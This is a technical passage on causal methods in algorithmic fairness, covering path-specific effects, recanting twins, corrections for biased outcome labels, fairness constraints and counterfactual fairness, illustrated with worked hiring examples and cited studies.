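The oldest of these substitutes are randomized interventional effects. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes them as giving each person a random value of the mediator, drawn from its distribution for a given value of A, instead of the value that person would have had. In the hiring example, a lottery would give each person an 80% chance of being on the list under A = 0 and a 50% chance under A = 1. We would then measure how much hiring changes when the firm runs the lottery at one group's rate instead of the other's. Being on the list would no longer depend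 on skills, so the firm would hire 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of people under A = 0 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% under A = 1. These effects therefore divide up a gap of 39 points, although the real gap is 30.

Randomized interventional effects can also indicate discrimination where nobody experiences any. Suppose half of all applicants would be on an alumni list only if they belonged to group 0, but they apply to firms that ignore the list. The other half are on the list whatever their group, and apply to firms that hire everyone on it and nobody else. Group membership does not affect anyone's chance of a job through the list. An analyst who cannot tell the two kinds of applicant apart would see 100% of people on the list under A = 0 and 50% under A = 1. Assigning places at random at those rates would leave half of the second kind without jobs under A = 1, so the measured effect would be −0.25. Díaz describes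 a similar counterexample and credits earlier work with discovering the problem.

Gong and Zhu propose a different substitute, the path intervention, which treats a cause as sending information along the arrows of the graph. They send a chosen value of A along one path and leave the values sent along the other paths unchanged. They also redraw the unrecorded background factors that affect variables on the chosen path, which makes the effect identifiable even with a recanting witness. For people in group 0, sending the value 1 along the path through the list gives a hiring rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Sending 0, their real group, gives 64% instead of the actual 80%, because a different person's diploma now determines who is on the list. The difference between the two rates, −0.24, measures how the firm would respond to a change in the signal when the list and the skills no longer belong to the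 same person.

### Recanting twins

Díaz also thinks of causes as transmitting information, and compares his approach to audit studies in which researchers change the name on a CV without changing the applicant. His method replaces only the recanting witness with a random draw, called a recanting twin, and does so on only one path at a time. To measure the unfair path, the analyst changes the person's own diploma on the path through the list and uses the skills of a randomly chosen person in group 0 on the fair path. To measure the fair path, the analyst changes the person's own diploma on that path and uses a randomly chosen person in group 1 to determine the place on the list.

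In the hiring example, the firm hires 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of people when the unfair path responds to group 1 and the skills come from a twin in group 0. It hires 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% when both correspond to group 0, so the twin effect of the unfair path is −0.24. The same calculation for the fair path gives 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. These add up to −0.39, so the method needs a leftover term of 0.09 to reach the real total. In the table, the original effects come from changing the unfair path first:

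| | Original effect | Recanting-twin effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair path | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.24 |
| Fair path | 0 to 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Leftover | none | 0.09 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 |

For the unfair path, the twin effect is outside the range of possible values for the original effect. For the fair path, the twin effect is negative, while the original is zero or positive. The original can be positive because, once the list has changed, up to 20% of people are on it but lack the skills, and changing their skills to match gets them hired.

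Díaz proves that twin effects are zero whenever a path affects nobody, so a nonzero twin effect is evidence that the path affects someone. This is an important advantage over randomized interventional effects. Twin effects are better suited to detecting an unfair path than to measuring how much harm it does.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, studied how closely twin effects match the originals. The two are identical for paths that avoid the recanting witness, and also for paths through it if the outcome is linear and has no interaction between the witness and the mediator. In the version of the hiring example where the two chances add, the twin effect and the original are both −0.15.

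For cases with interactions, Le and colleagues ran simulations in which they generated each person's witness under both values of A. This let them calculate the original effects, which is impossible with real data. They tried 320 combinations of settings, varying the strength of the interaction and the correlation between a person's two values of the witness, among other things. They then ranked four paths by the size of their effects. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the twin and original rankings differed in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. The abstract gives a range of 15% to 56% across scenarios, with an upper end slightly below the highest figure in the results.

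Disagreements about sign were less common. In the same four scenarios, the twin effect had the wrong sign in 8.1% to 27.5% of settings for the path directly from the witness to the outcome, like the skills in the hiring example, and in 18.4% to 36.7% for the path through a further mediator, like the list. Some of these errors were small. When the witness and the outcome were binary and the mediator was continuous, effects with opposite signs typically differed by less than 0.05.

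These percentages depend on settings that Le and colleagues chose, not settings taken from a real application. Both kinds of disagreement were more common when a person's two values of the witness were negatively correlated. A negative correlation would be surprising for a diploma, since people who would finish school in one group are probably more likely to finish in the other too. But the correlation cannot be observed, and a positive one does not guarantee agreement. In the hiring example, the correlation is positive at the largest possible overlap, and the fair path still has a twin effect of −0.15 when the original is 0.

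Le and colleagues also derive bounds that can be calculated from data on how far the twin effect can be from the original when the outcome is binary. For the unfair path in the hiring example, the bound is 0.56. The true difference cannot exceed 0.26, so the bound is correct but loose here.

*General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) suggests that analysts can potentially read twin effects as the originals if the leftover term is not significantly different from zero. In the paper's own illustration, the term was 0.0019 (95% confidence interval 0.0016 to 0.0021), so the check failed. But the path that accounted for 80% of the total effect did not go through the shared variable, so the substitution did not affect it.

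Passing the check can be misleading. Suppose 20% of people in the hiring example would have a diploma in group 1, instead of 50%, and the firm still requires both the skills and the list. The leftover is then exactly zero, but the twin effect of the unfair path is −0.48, while the original effect is between −0.8 and −0.6. In the simulations by Le and colleagues, the size of the leftover also did not predict whether the twin effects would have the right sign or ranking.

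## Biased outcome records: when training with the attribute corrects them and when it fails

Dividing an effect between fair and unfair paths requires a causal graph, but a simpler method for correcting biased outcome records needs only the records. The analyst trains a model with the protected attribute included, then removes the attribute's influence from the predictions. This recovers fair outcomes if discrimination adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each group and no legitimate factor has the same effect. Analysts usually cannot rule out such a factor from the records alone.

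### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

Suppose the recorded outcome is

```
Y = f(x) + h(A) + noise
```

where f(x) is the fair contribution of the legitimate variables x, and h(A) is the amount that discrimination adds for each group. For the firm's ratings, h would be 0 for group 0 and −d for group 1. With enough data and a suitable model, training on x and A recovers f(x) + h(A). The analyst then calculates each person's prediction under every value of A and averages these predictions, with the same weights for everyone. The result is f(x) plus a constant.

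Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed an early method of this kind for models that set prices or decide eligibility. They aimed to stop variables such as postcodes from acting as proxies while losing less accuracy than a ban on those variables would. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call their version "train then mask". It gives everyone the same value of the attribute when predicting, then shifts all the scores by the constant that makes them most accurate. In legal scholarship, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list, among their options for regulating AI, a requirement that firms use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

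*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) uses a loan example to show why deleting the protected attribute before training is worse than keeping it. A fair clerk sets an applicant's interest rate at a base rate minus x1, the applicant's relative salary. A discriminating clerk also adds A, which is positive for non-White applicants and negative for White ones. The file also includes x2, which encodes the applicant's postcode. It has no bearing on the fair rate, but its correlation with race is r.

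Suppose all three variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and salary is unrelated to the other two. A linear regression on the discriminating clerk's decisions then gives

```
with A in the data:      base − x1 + A
with A deleted:          base − x1 + r·x2
with A averaged out:     base − x1
```

When race (A) is left out of the regression, postcode predicts part of the racial surcharge, so people's rates still depend partly on where they live. The mean squared error relative to the fair rates is 1 with race in the model and r² without it. If r is 0.8, deleting race removes only 36% of the error, while including race in training and then averaging it out removes all of it.

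The constant is zero here because the surcharge averages zero. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, prove the general result and call a nonzero constant practically irrelevant because it affects everyone in the same way. That is true if the firm only ranks people, but the constant can matter if the firm uses a fixed cut-off. If supervisors marked group 1 down by 10 points and the groups are the same size, averaging takes 5 points off everyone's fair rating. An employee with a true performance of 68 then gets 63 and misses a cut-off of 65.

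Train then mask has the advantage of not assuming that the group with worse outcomes is the one facing discrimination. Ghili and colleagues give an example with eight college applicants. The college rejects one applicant from the protected group and admits one from the other group with the same SAT score and extracurricular record. But the protected group has stronger applicants overall, so the college admits three of that group's four applicants and only two of the other four. Equalising the admission rates would make the discrimination worse, whereas train then mask would increase the protected group's lead.

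### Simulations with planted discrimination

To test the method, Grabowicz and colleagues generated fair decisions, added discrimination to them, trained models on the result and compared the predictions with the original fair decisions. They measured what they call resilience:

```
resilience = error of an ordinary model trained on fair decisions
             ÷ error of the tested model
```

Both errors are measured against the fair decisions. A resilience of 1 means the model did as well as if it had been trained on no discriminatory decisions.

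In the main simulation, the log-odds of a favourable decision were x1 in the fair data and x1 + βA in the training data. Grabowicz and colleagues set β to 0 for no discrimination and to 5 for strong discrimination. They also varied the correlation between x1 and A, and averaged the results over 100 random datasets for each setting. The methods had no information about whether the training data contained discrimination.

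When there was no discrimination, most of the fair-learning methods made the model worse by correcting for it anyway. Averaging did no damage, and neither did a method based on envy-freeness, which aims for each group to prefer its own treatment to the other's. When there was strong discrimination, averaging stayed highly resilient at every correlation. Ordinary training without A became less resilient as the correlation grew, because x1 increasingly served as a proxy for A. Hardt and colleagues' method for enforcing equalized odds did badly throughout, because it lets decisions depend directly on A.

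Averaging was only slightly more resilient than ordinary training for yes-or-no decisions, but much more resilient for numerical outcomes, across 1,000 datasets with randomly chosen coefficients. With neural networks and a non-linear f, averaging beat training without the attribute in 80% of the datasets with direct discrimination.

Grabowicz and colleagues also introduced discrimination into a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They labelled half the blond men in the training set "not blond". They then added coloured marks to the photographs to indicate sex and trained a network on them. For each test photograph, they averaged the network's predictions, made once with the male mark and once with the female mark. The resulting error was close to that of a network trained on the correct labels. A network trained without the marks did poorly, especially on blond men,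 because it used features such as face shape as proxies for sex.

The proof does not cover this case, because the planted bias affected only men who were blond rather than all men equally. Averaging could still work, however. For an obviously blond person, a network might predict a 100% chance of the label "blond" with the female mark and 50% with the male mark. The average is 75%, which is above 50%, so the person would still be correctly classified as blond.

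The researchers had decided that A should have no effect on any of these fair outcomes. They did not know the fair outcomes in two real datasets, on reoffending and credit, so they could measure only accuracy on the recorded outcomes and differences between groups. On these datasets, averaging performed about as well as deleting the attribute.

### When qualifications count for less in one group

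Discrimination may change how much a qualification counts instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose everyone deserves a rating equal to x, but supervisors give group 1 only half credit:

```
group 0:    Y = x
group 1:    Y = 0.5x
```

If the analyst puts a weight of w on group 0 when averaging, the averaged prediction is (0.5 + 0.5w)x, so its slope is between 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the slope is 0.75, and an employee in group 1 with an x of 80, who deserves 80 but has a recorded rating of 40, gets a prediction of 60.

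The same records would arise if supervisors were accurate but x predicted performance only half as well in group 1. This could happen if x were a test designed for people who went to group 0's schools. The correct prediction for the employee would then be 40, and 60 would be too high. Averaging gives the wrong prediction in both cases, and one cannot tell from the records whether it is too high or too low.

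With only one qualification, the averaged scores at least rank people correctly if everyone deserves x. A second qualification can reverse the ranking. Suppose everyone deserves the sum of a test score and an experience score, but supervisors halve the test score in group 1. One candidate scores 80 on the test and 30 for experience, and another scores 40 and 65. They deserve 110 and 105, but averaging over the two groups with equal weights gives them 90 and 95.

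Ghili and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this second example. It requires separability, meaning that the model can rank two members of the same group without knowing which group they belong to. In this example, group 0's formula puts the first candidate ahead by 110 to 105, while group 1's puts the second ahead by 85 to 70. The example with one qualification satisfies separability, but its predicted ratings are still wrong. Separability therefore allows people to be ranked consistently, but it does not establish that their recorded ratings were fair.

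Instead of averaging over groups, one can predict as if everyone belonged to the same group. The test then gets full weight if that group is group 0 and half weight if it is group 1. With additive discrimination, the choice of group does not matter because it only changes the constant, but here it means deciding which group's ratings are correct. In one experiment, Ghili and colleagues treated everyone as female and Black, which would be the wrong choice if employers undervalued Black women's qualifications.

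### Missing and biased variables

Even when the effect of group membership is purely additive, h(A) may represent a legitimate variable that nobody recorded. Suppose the firm's 10-point gap comes entirely from experience, which is missing from the file, and the recorded variables have the same distribution in both groups. The fitted h is the same as before. With groups of equal size, averaging gives both groups a mean prediction of 65, although their true averages are 70 and 60, so it underrates group 0 by 5 points and overrates group 1 by 5. If the gap had been due to discrimination, the same predictions would have been correct except for the constant.

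Ghili and colleagues trained models on a census dataset of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their unconstrained linear model predicted a high income for 24.8% of men and 7.8% of women. Deleting sex from the data narrowed this 17-point gap only to 16.3 points, whereas train then mask narrowed it to 9.2. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.3%. But they measured accuracy against actual incomes, which may reflect discrimination, so these figures do not show whether the method removed discrimination or the effect of a factor missing from the dataset.

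Grabowicz and colleagues repeated their simulations with one legitimate variable hidden during training. All the methods predicted fair decisions considerably less accurately, though averaging still did better than most of the others. The researchers had built discrimination into these simulations, so the comparisons do not help an analyst who is unsure whether h(A) contains any.

The variables in x may also be biased. Grabowicz and colleagues mention the literacy requirements for voting under the Jim Crow laws, which applied to people after the state had limited their access to education. Averaging race out of a model of who could vote would still keep the full effect of literacy. They propose treating the biased variable as another outcome. The analyst predicts literacy from race and other variables, averages out race, and uses the corrected literacy in the model of voting. A refined version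 subtracts only the estimated effect of race from each person's recorded value, which preserves individual differences that the model cannot explain.

This worked in simulations where Grabowicz and colleagues had added bias to x. In practice, the analyst must know which variables are biased and assume that the whole group difference left in each one, after accounting for the other variables, is unfair. If biased supervisors at a previous employer caused only 4 points of a 10-point group difference in reference scores, the correction would still remove all 10.

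### When more information makes predictions worse

When the recorded outcome is biased, adding an ordinary variable to a model can also make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, compare a model that predicts a biased outcome from variables X with one that also uses a variable V. They prove that adding V makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people with the same X, V's correlations with the biased and true outcomes have opposite signs. This simple rule applies when the model's prediction is linear in V.

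Suppose the firm has several branches, some with more lenient supervisors than others. An employee's rating is the sum of their performance, their branch's leniency and luck, and only luck changes from year to year. The firm uses last year's ratings to predict next year's. Of two employees with the same rating last year, the one at the more lenient branch probably performed worse but will probably get the higher rating next year. Adding the branch's leniency to the model therefore makes it better at predicting ratings but worse at predicting performance.

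If performance, leniency and luck are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the mean squared errors are:

| Model trained to predict next year's rating | Error for ratings | Error for performance |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's rating only | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| Last year's rating and leniency | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Trained with leniency, then averaged over it | 1.84 | 1.44 |

Averaging predicts performance best in this table, but last year's rating is still too high for people at lenient branches. Subtracting the leniency from that rating before predicting would reduce the error to 0.80, but the firm would need to know that the difference between branches came from lenient supervisors and not from better employees.

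Zanger-Tishler and colleagues developed the argument using neighbourhoods and arrests, and they found a similar pattern when health costs were used as a proxy for medical need. An analyst can calculate V's correlation with the biased outcome but usually has to assume the sign of its correlation with the true one. The researchers recommend obtaining the true outcome for at least a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model could show which variables to leave out. They also show that the usual advice to include every variable is sound if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by noise unrelated to the predictors. Discrimination does not meet this condition because it depends on group membership.

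### Using a fairness constraint to undo label bias

Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy on the recorded outcomes. But when those outcomes are biased, training with a constraint can recover the most accurate rule for the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires that people with a positive outcome have the same chance of a positive decision in each group.

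Suppose the best rule accepts the same share of each group, and 80% of the people it accepts are qualified, compared with 20% of those it rejects. Raters label everyone in group 0 correctly but mark a random 60% of the qualified people in group 1 as unqualified. Among the people in group 1 whom the best rule accepts, only 32% are then labeled qualified, so a model trained purely for accuracy will reject all of them.

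The best rule still satisfies the equal opportunity constraint on the biased labels, because the raters' mistakes do not depend on whether the rule would accept someone. But a rule that rejects everyone in group 1 can satisfy the constraint only by rejecting everyone in group 0 too. Measured against the biased labels, rejecting 100 people whom the best rule accepts avoids 36 errors if they are in group 1 but adds 60 if they are in group 0. Training with the constraint therefore recovers the best rule if group 1 makes up less than 62.5% of the data. Above that share, the rule that satisfies the constraint and is most accurate on the biased labels rejects everyone.

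Other remedies depend more on the type of bias. Equalized odds can recover the best rule when some qualified members of group 1 are missing from the data. It cannot when raters have mislabelled them as unqualified, because it also requires equal acceptance rates among people labelled unqualified, and many of those in group 1 are really qualified. Giving more weight to group 1's positive labels, so that both groups have the same share of positives, works for either problem alone but can fail when both occur.

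These results depend on the groups being equally qualified, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge may not be realistic. Suppose the best rule accepts 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, with the same error rates as before. It would accept 80% of the qualified people in group 0 and 57% of those in group 1. Because these rates differ, equal opportunity would rule it out even if every label were correct.

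*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models. The most accurate rule must still be fair and robust, and the amount of bias must satisfy certain conditions. An analyst who has only the biased data has to assume that the most accurate rule is fair and robust.

### The desert decision rule

Some assumptions make it possible to estimate both the fair decisions and the amount of bias without assuming that the groups are equally qualified overall. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the "desert decision" as the one a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes it, but they show that the records identify its probability under three assumptions:

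- Among people with the same recorded legitimate variables, the chance of deserving a favourable decision does not depend on the protected attribute.
- Unfairness runs in one direction. The disadvantaged group never gets favourable decisions it does not deserve, and the advantaged group always gets those it does deserve.
- The data include a variable that helps predict the deserved decision but does not affect how often decision-makers depart from it.

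Suppose a firm's applicants also take an independent skills test whose results the managers never see. The firm hires these shares of otherwise similar applicants:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 68% | 44% |
| Disadvantaged group | 30% | 15% |

In the disadvantaged group, managers turn away the same fraction of deserving applicants in both columns. Since 30% is twice 15%, people who passed must be twice as likely to deserve the job as people who failed. In the advantaged group, managers reject 32% of those who passed and 56% of those who failed. These rejections are the same fraction of the undeserving applicants in each column. If t is the share of people who failed the test but deserve the job, then

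```
(1 − 2t) / (1 − t) = 32 / 56
```

and t is 0.3. So 60% of those who passed and 30% of those who failed deserve the job. It follows that managers reject half of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and hire 20% of the undeserving ones in the advantaged group.

The answer depends heavily on the first assumption. Without it, everyone in the table could have received the decision they deserved, and an unrecorded legitimate variable could explain the differences between the groups. Zhang and colleagues provide a formula for when the analyst specifies how much more often the advantaged group deserves a favourable decision. If that difference is 10 percentage points in both columns, the estimated share of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group whom managers reject falls from 50% to 44%. If it is 38 points among people who passed and 29 among people who failed, the estimate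 falls to zero. The records are equally consistent with all of these possibilities.

Under the assumptions, the advantaged group must do at least as well as the other group in both columns, and passing the test must change both groups' hiring rates in the same direction. Both conditions can be checked, but the table satisfies them even if there was no discrimination. Zhang and colleagues say that meeting these conditions does not establish the assumptions, and they recommend sensitivity analysis.

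In simulations with 2,000 people, the new method ranked a randomly chosen deserving person above an undeserving one 80% of the time. An ordinary model trained on the recorded decisions did so 60% of the time with the protected attribute and 76% without it. But at predicting the recorded decisions, the ordinary model with the attribute scored 77% and the new method 60%. Someone choosing between these two by accuracy on the records would therefore pick the one that was worse at finding deserving people.

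Those figures are from simulations in which all three assumptions held. Zhang and colleagues then broke one of these assumptions by giving unfairness a 10% chance of running in the opposite direction. Their 95% confidence intervals for the total rate of unfair decisions contained the true value only 85% of the time with 2,000 people and 84% with 4,000. Doubling the data did not help because the error came from the broken assumption.

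Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned Black- or White-sounding names. The first assumption is unusually plausible here because random assignment makes the two groups of résumés similar except for the names. The estimated share of unfair decisions was 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.4%). Because half the résumés had each kind of name, the first two assumptions imply that this share is half the gap in callback rates, which was 3.2 percentage points. The third assumption is needed only to divide the total between discrimination against Black applicants and favouritism towards White ones. They attribute most of the total to discrimination, and found a cluster of high estimates for sales representatives.

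For the third assumption, they used the quality category that the experimenters had assigned to each résumé. Employers did not see this category, but they saw the extra experience, honours and skills that put a résumé in the higher one. If employers discounted these credentials more on résumés with Black-sounding names, quality would affect the amount of discrimination and the division could be wrong. The experimental evidence also does not fully support the second assumption. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported no reverse discrimination, but an average difference in one direction does not rule out that some employers favoured Black-sounding names.

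### Fair representations and biased test data

Some neural-network methods use fair representation learning instead of correcting predictions. They aim to remove information about a person's group from the network's internal summary of each input while keeping as much other information as possible.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that such a method cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. They call a method effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the summary loses nothing that helps to predict the test labels.

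The argument assumes that ordinary training keeps only information that helps predict the labels. Any group information it keeps must then help predict the training labels, and also the test labels if the test data have the same distribution. In that case, removing it loses useful information, so the method can be harmless only if there was no group information to remove.

This affects how researchers should interpret the usual test of a model, which uses a randomly held-out part of the dataset. If supervisors marked down group 1 throughout the dataset, the test ratings contain the same markdown as the training ratings. A model that removed the markdown would predict actual performance better but appear less accurate in the test.

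The proof leaves open whether fair representations help when the test data are unbiased. Jones and colleagues tested this in 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They treated the original data as unbiased and added bias to one group by removing examples, corrupting images or changing diagnoses. When they trained on corrupted images, fair representations improved accuracy for the affected group in datasets where group membership was easy to recognise from the images. The method helped little against label bias, which they introduced by changing diagnoses. Where group membership was hard to recognise, the method often made predictions considerably worse for both groups, possibly because the features that revealed group membership were closely tied to those that revealed disease.

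Jones and colleagues point out that this comparison is hard to run with real bias. It requires a biased training set and an unbiased test set, and anyone with unbiased data could train on that instead.

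## Fair prediction from an assumed causal model

Each of these corrections depends on a condition that analysts cannot confirm from the biased records. Some instead write down a model of what they believe causes each variable and calculate fair predictions from it. Readers can then see and dispute the assumptions, although several conflicting models may fit the data equally well.

### Changing one person's group

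Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced this standard and a way to calculate it. The calculation needs equations as well as a causal graph, because a graph can show that group membership affects a test score but not by how much or for whom.

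Suppose group 0 averages 70 on an employment test and group 1 averages 60. The analyst assumes that

```
score = 70 − 10A + U
```

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's score and has the same distribution in both groups. For a candidate in group 1 who scored 65, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer her background factors. Since 65 = 60 + U, her U is 5.
2. Change her group by setting A to 0, leaving U alone.
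3. Predict again. She would have scored 75.

A firm that hires everyone who scores at least 70 would reject her but would have hired her if she had been in group 0, so its rule is counterfactually unfair. A rule that uses only U would treat her the same in both cases. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

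In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer leaves race out of its model, it overcharges that group. If it includes race in a linear model, it can work out how much of a driver's taste for red reflects aggression.

The version with the weakest assumptions uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect, but few such variables exist for race or sex. A stronger version adds an unrecorded factor, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates it from the variables it influences. The strongest version uses equations like the one above, which determine each person's U exactly.

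Kusner and colleagues tried the two stronger versions on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. The prediction error was 0.918 using exact background factors and 0.929 using estimated knowledge, compared with 0.873 using all the variables and 0.894 leaving out only race and sex. But they believed that race and sex had biased the first-year grades too, so the higher errors do not show that the fair predictions were worse at identifying able students.

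They also checked whether the ordinary models were counterfactually fair. To do this, they assumed that their knowledge model was true and used it to generate versions of the students with a different race or sex. Changing race altered the predictions, while changing sex made little difference. This check does not test whether the knowledge model is correct.

Counterfactual fairness also removes more than the decision-maker's own discrimination. Kusner and colleagues apply it even when the data accurately record who defaulted on a loan, if group membership affects default, because the effect may come from a society that treats the group badly. Under this standard, an employer cannot use a real difference in qualifications if group membership caused it.

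*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that if gender, department and admission have no unrecorded common causes, counterfactual fairness requires equal admission rates for men and women. Berkeley admitted a larger share of men, so under that assumption its admissions fail the standard, even though men and women were admitted at similar rates within departments. An analyst can reach this conclusion without choosing any equations for the causal model.

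### Different counterfactuals from the same data

The equation for the test assumes that belonging to group 1 lowers everyone's score by exactly 10 points. The data show only that the groups' average scores differ by 10 points. Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* how much depends on this assumption.

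Silva gives each person two normally distributed scores, one for each group they might have belonged to. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so the correlation between them is unknown. Recording every common cause would not reveal it, nor would an experiment that somehow assigned group membership at random.

Take a candidate in group 1 who scored 70, which is one standard deviation above her group's average if the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. The data fit every row of this table equally well:

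| Correlation between a person's two scores | Her score had she been in group 0 | Her standing in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 80 | 1 standard deviation above average |
| 0.5 | 75 on average, give or take 8.7 | 0.5 above average, on average |
| 0 | 70 on average, give or take 10 | Average, on average |

A firm could rank people within their own group, which gives both groups the same distribution of ranks. This rule is counterfactually fair if the correlation is 1 and unfair if it is 0 or 0.5. Similar information was missing in the diploma example, but it mattered only because a fair and an unfair path shared a variable. Here it matters even with a single arrow from group to score, because counterfactual fairness concerns one person rather than an average.

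In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that causal modelling adds little. They reported that two simple methods beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva agrees that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal graph, but rejects their proof of the converse. He argues that they construct a variable from the predictions and then mistake it for people's real background factors.

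Kusner and colleagues, who made the original proposal, warn that even experiments on every variable generally could not falsify the equations, which they describe as provisional conjectures. They still prefer using the equations to constraining the average effect, because an average can hide opposite effects on different people, as it did with the job advertisement.

### Correcting only the unfair paths

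An employer who may lawfully reward experience will want a method that removes discrimination without removing differences in experience. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, by Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam, does this by correcting only the variables that lie on unfair paths. A small linear model with invented numbers shows the idea:

```
reference  = 50 − 4A + U1
experience = 20 − 6A + 0.5 × reference + U2
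rating     = reference + experience − 3A
```

Suppose everyone agrees that former supervisors unfairly took 4 points off group 1's references, and that current supervisors unfairly take 3 points off its ratings. The 6-point difference in experience is legitimate. A bad reference also makes it harder to gain experience, so some of the unfairness reaches the rating through experience.

| Path from group to rating | Effect | Correction |
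|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3 | Removed |
| Through the reference | −4 | Removed |
| Through the reference, then experience | −2 | Removed |
| Through experience alone | −6 | Kept |
| **Total** | **−15** | **−6 remains** |

An employee in group 1 with a reference of 56 and an experience score of 45 has a rating of 98. The method raises her reference to 60 and her experience to 47, since half of the extra 4 points carries over. It also leaves out the 3-point markdown, so her fair rating is 107. The correction adds 9 points for everyone in group 1 and preserves the differences between individuals.

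Other methods lose some of those differences. According to Chiappa and Gillam, an earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser keeps the unfair effect close to zero while fitting the model, then averages over every variable that an unfair path passes through. Here it would average over both references and experience, leaving one prediction for each group. Kilbertus and colleagues' method would use experience minus half the reference, which cancels the bias but discards everything else in the reference.

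Chiappa and Gillam tested their correction on Berkeley records for 4,526 applicants. They first altered the admission decisions to favour men over women, so they knew which causal path was unfair. A model using department and sex correctly predicted 71.6% of the altered decisions. The target was 67.9%, the accuracy of a model using only department, and the corrected model reached 67.1%.

They had no such knowledge for the Adult dataset, the census data on who earns more than $50,000. They classed the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Midway through training, the correction reduced accuracy from 82.9% to 80.2%, compared with 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's method. Further training lowered the corrected accuracy to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier.

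That decline occurred with a safeguard against wrong equations in place. If the assumed equation for references omits something, the estimated U1 absorbs the error. The estimate may then differ between groups and bring group information back into the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalise differences between the groups' distributions of estimated background factors. But matching these distributions does not show that the equations are right for individuals. In the table of test scores, the groups' standings matched whatever the correlation.

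### Dividing the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Auditors often want to explain a gap between groups rather than correct each person's prediction, and they can do so with averages. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) divide such a gap into three parts in *Fairness in Decision-Making*. The direct part comes from the attribute itself, the indirect part passes through mediators, and the spurious part comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision.

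They illustrate the spurious part with a company that hires only people with more education, in an invented society where education makes people less religious. The company hires every non-believer and no believers, although religion has no effect on its decisions. Because religion has no total causal effect on hiring, testing for one doesn't explain the gap. In the three-part formula, the whole gap is spurious, because education is a common cause of religion and hiring. Whether that part is discriminatory is a separate question, and here the company is legally allowed to require education.

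The parts of the overall gap can also offset each other. In one simulation, the overall gap was below one percentage point, while the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to close the overall gap almost never limits the separate parts.

In a linear model, the three parts simply add up to the gap. Otherwise, the formula has to measure some of them in the opposite direction, and it comes in two versions that can disagree. Suppose a firm's hiring depends on group and on whether applicants have a degree, with no common causes:

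| | Hired with a degree | Hired without a degree | Share with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The firm hires 52% of group 0 and 24% of group 1, a gap of 28 points. If it treated group 0's applicants as members of group 1, it would hire 28% of them, so the direct part is 24 points and the indirect part is 4. If it treated group 1's applicants as members of group 0, it would hire 36% of them, so the direct part is 12 points and the indirect part is 16. Both splits satisfy the formula. A court would need the 12-point direct part to work out how many group 1 applicants lost a job through unequal treatment.

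The calculation requires only the rates in the table, provided the records include every common cause. The analyst also doesn't need to know the full causal graph. In Plečko and Bareinboim's "standard fairness model," the analyst sorts variables into common causes and mediators but need not say how the variables in each set affect one another. The clustering approach in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) requires even less causal knowledge.

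Sorting variables this way does not separate fair mediators from unfair ones. In the example with references and experience, the standard fairness model would give a single indirect effect of 12 points. An employer who accepts only the 6 points that run through experience alone would still need the more detailed graph to isolate them.

### Choosing which parts to keep

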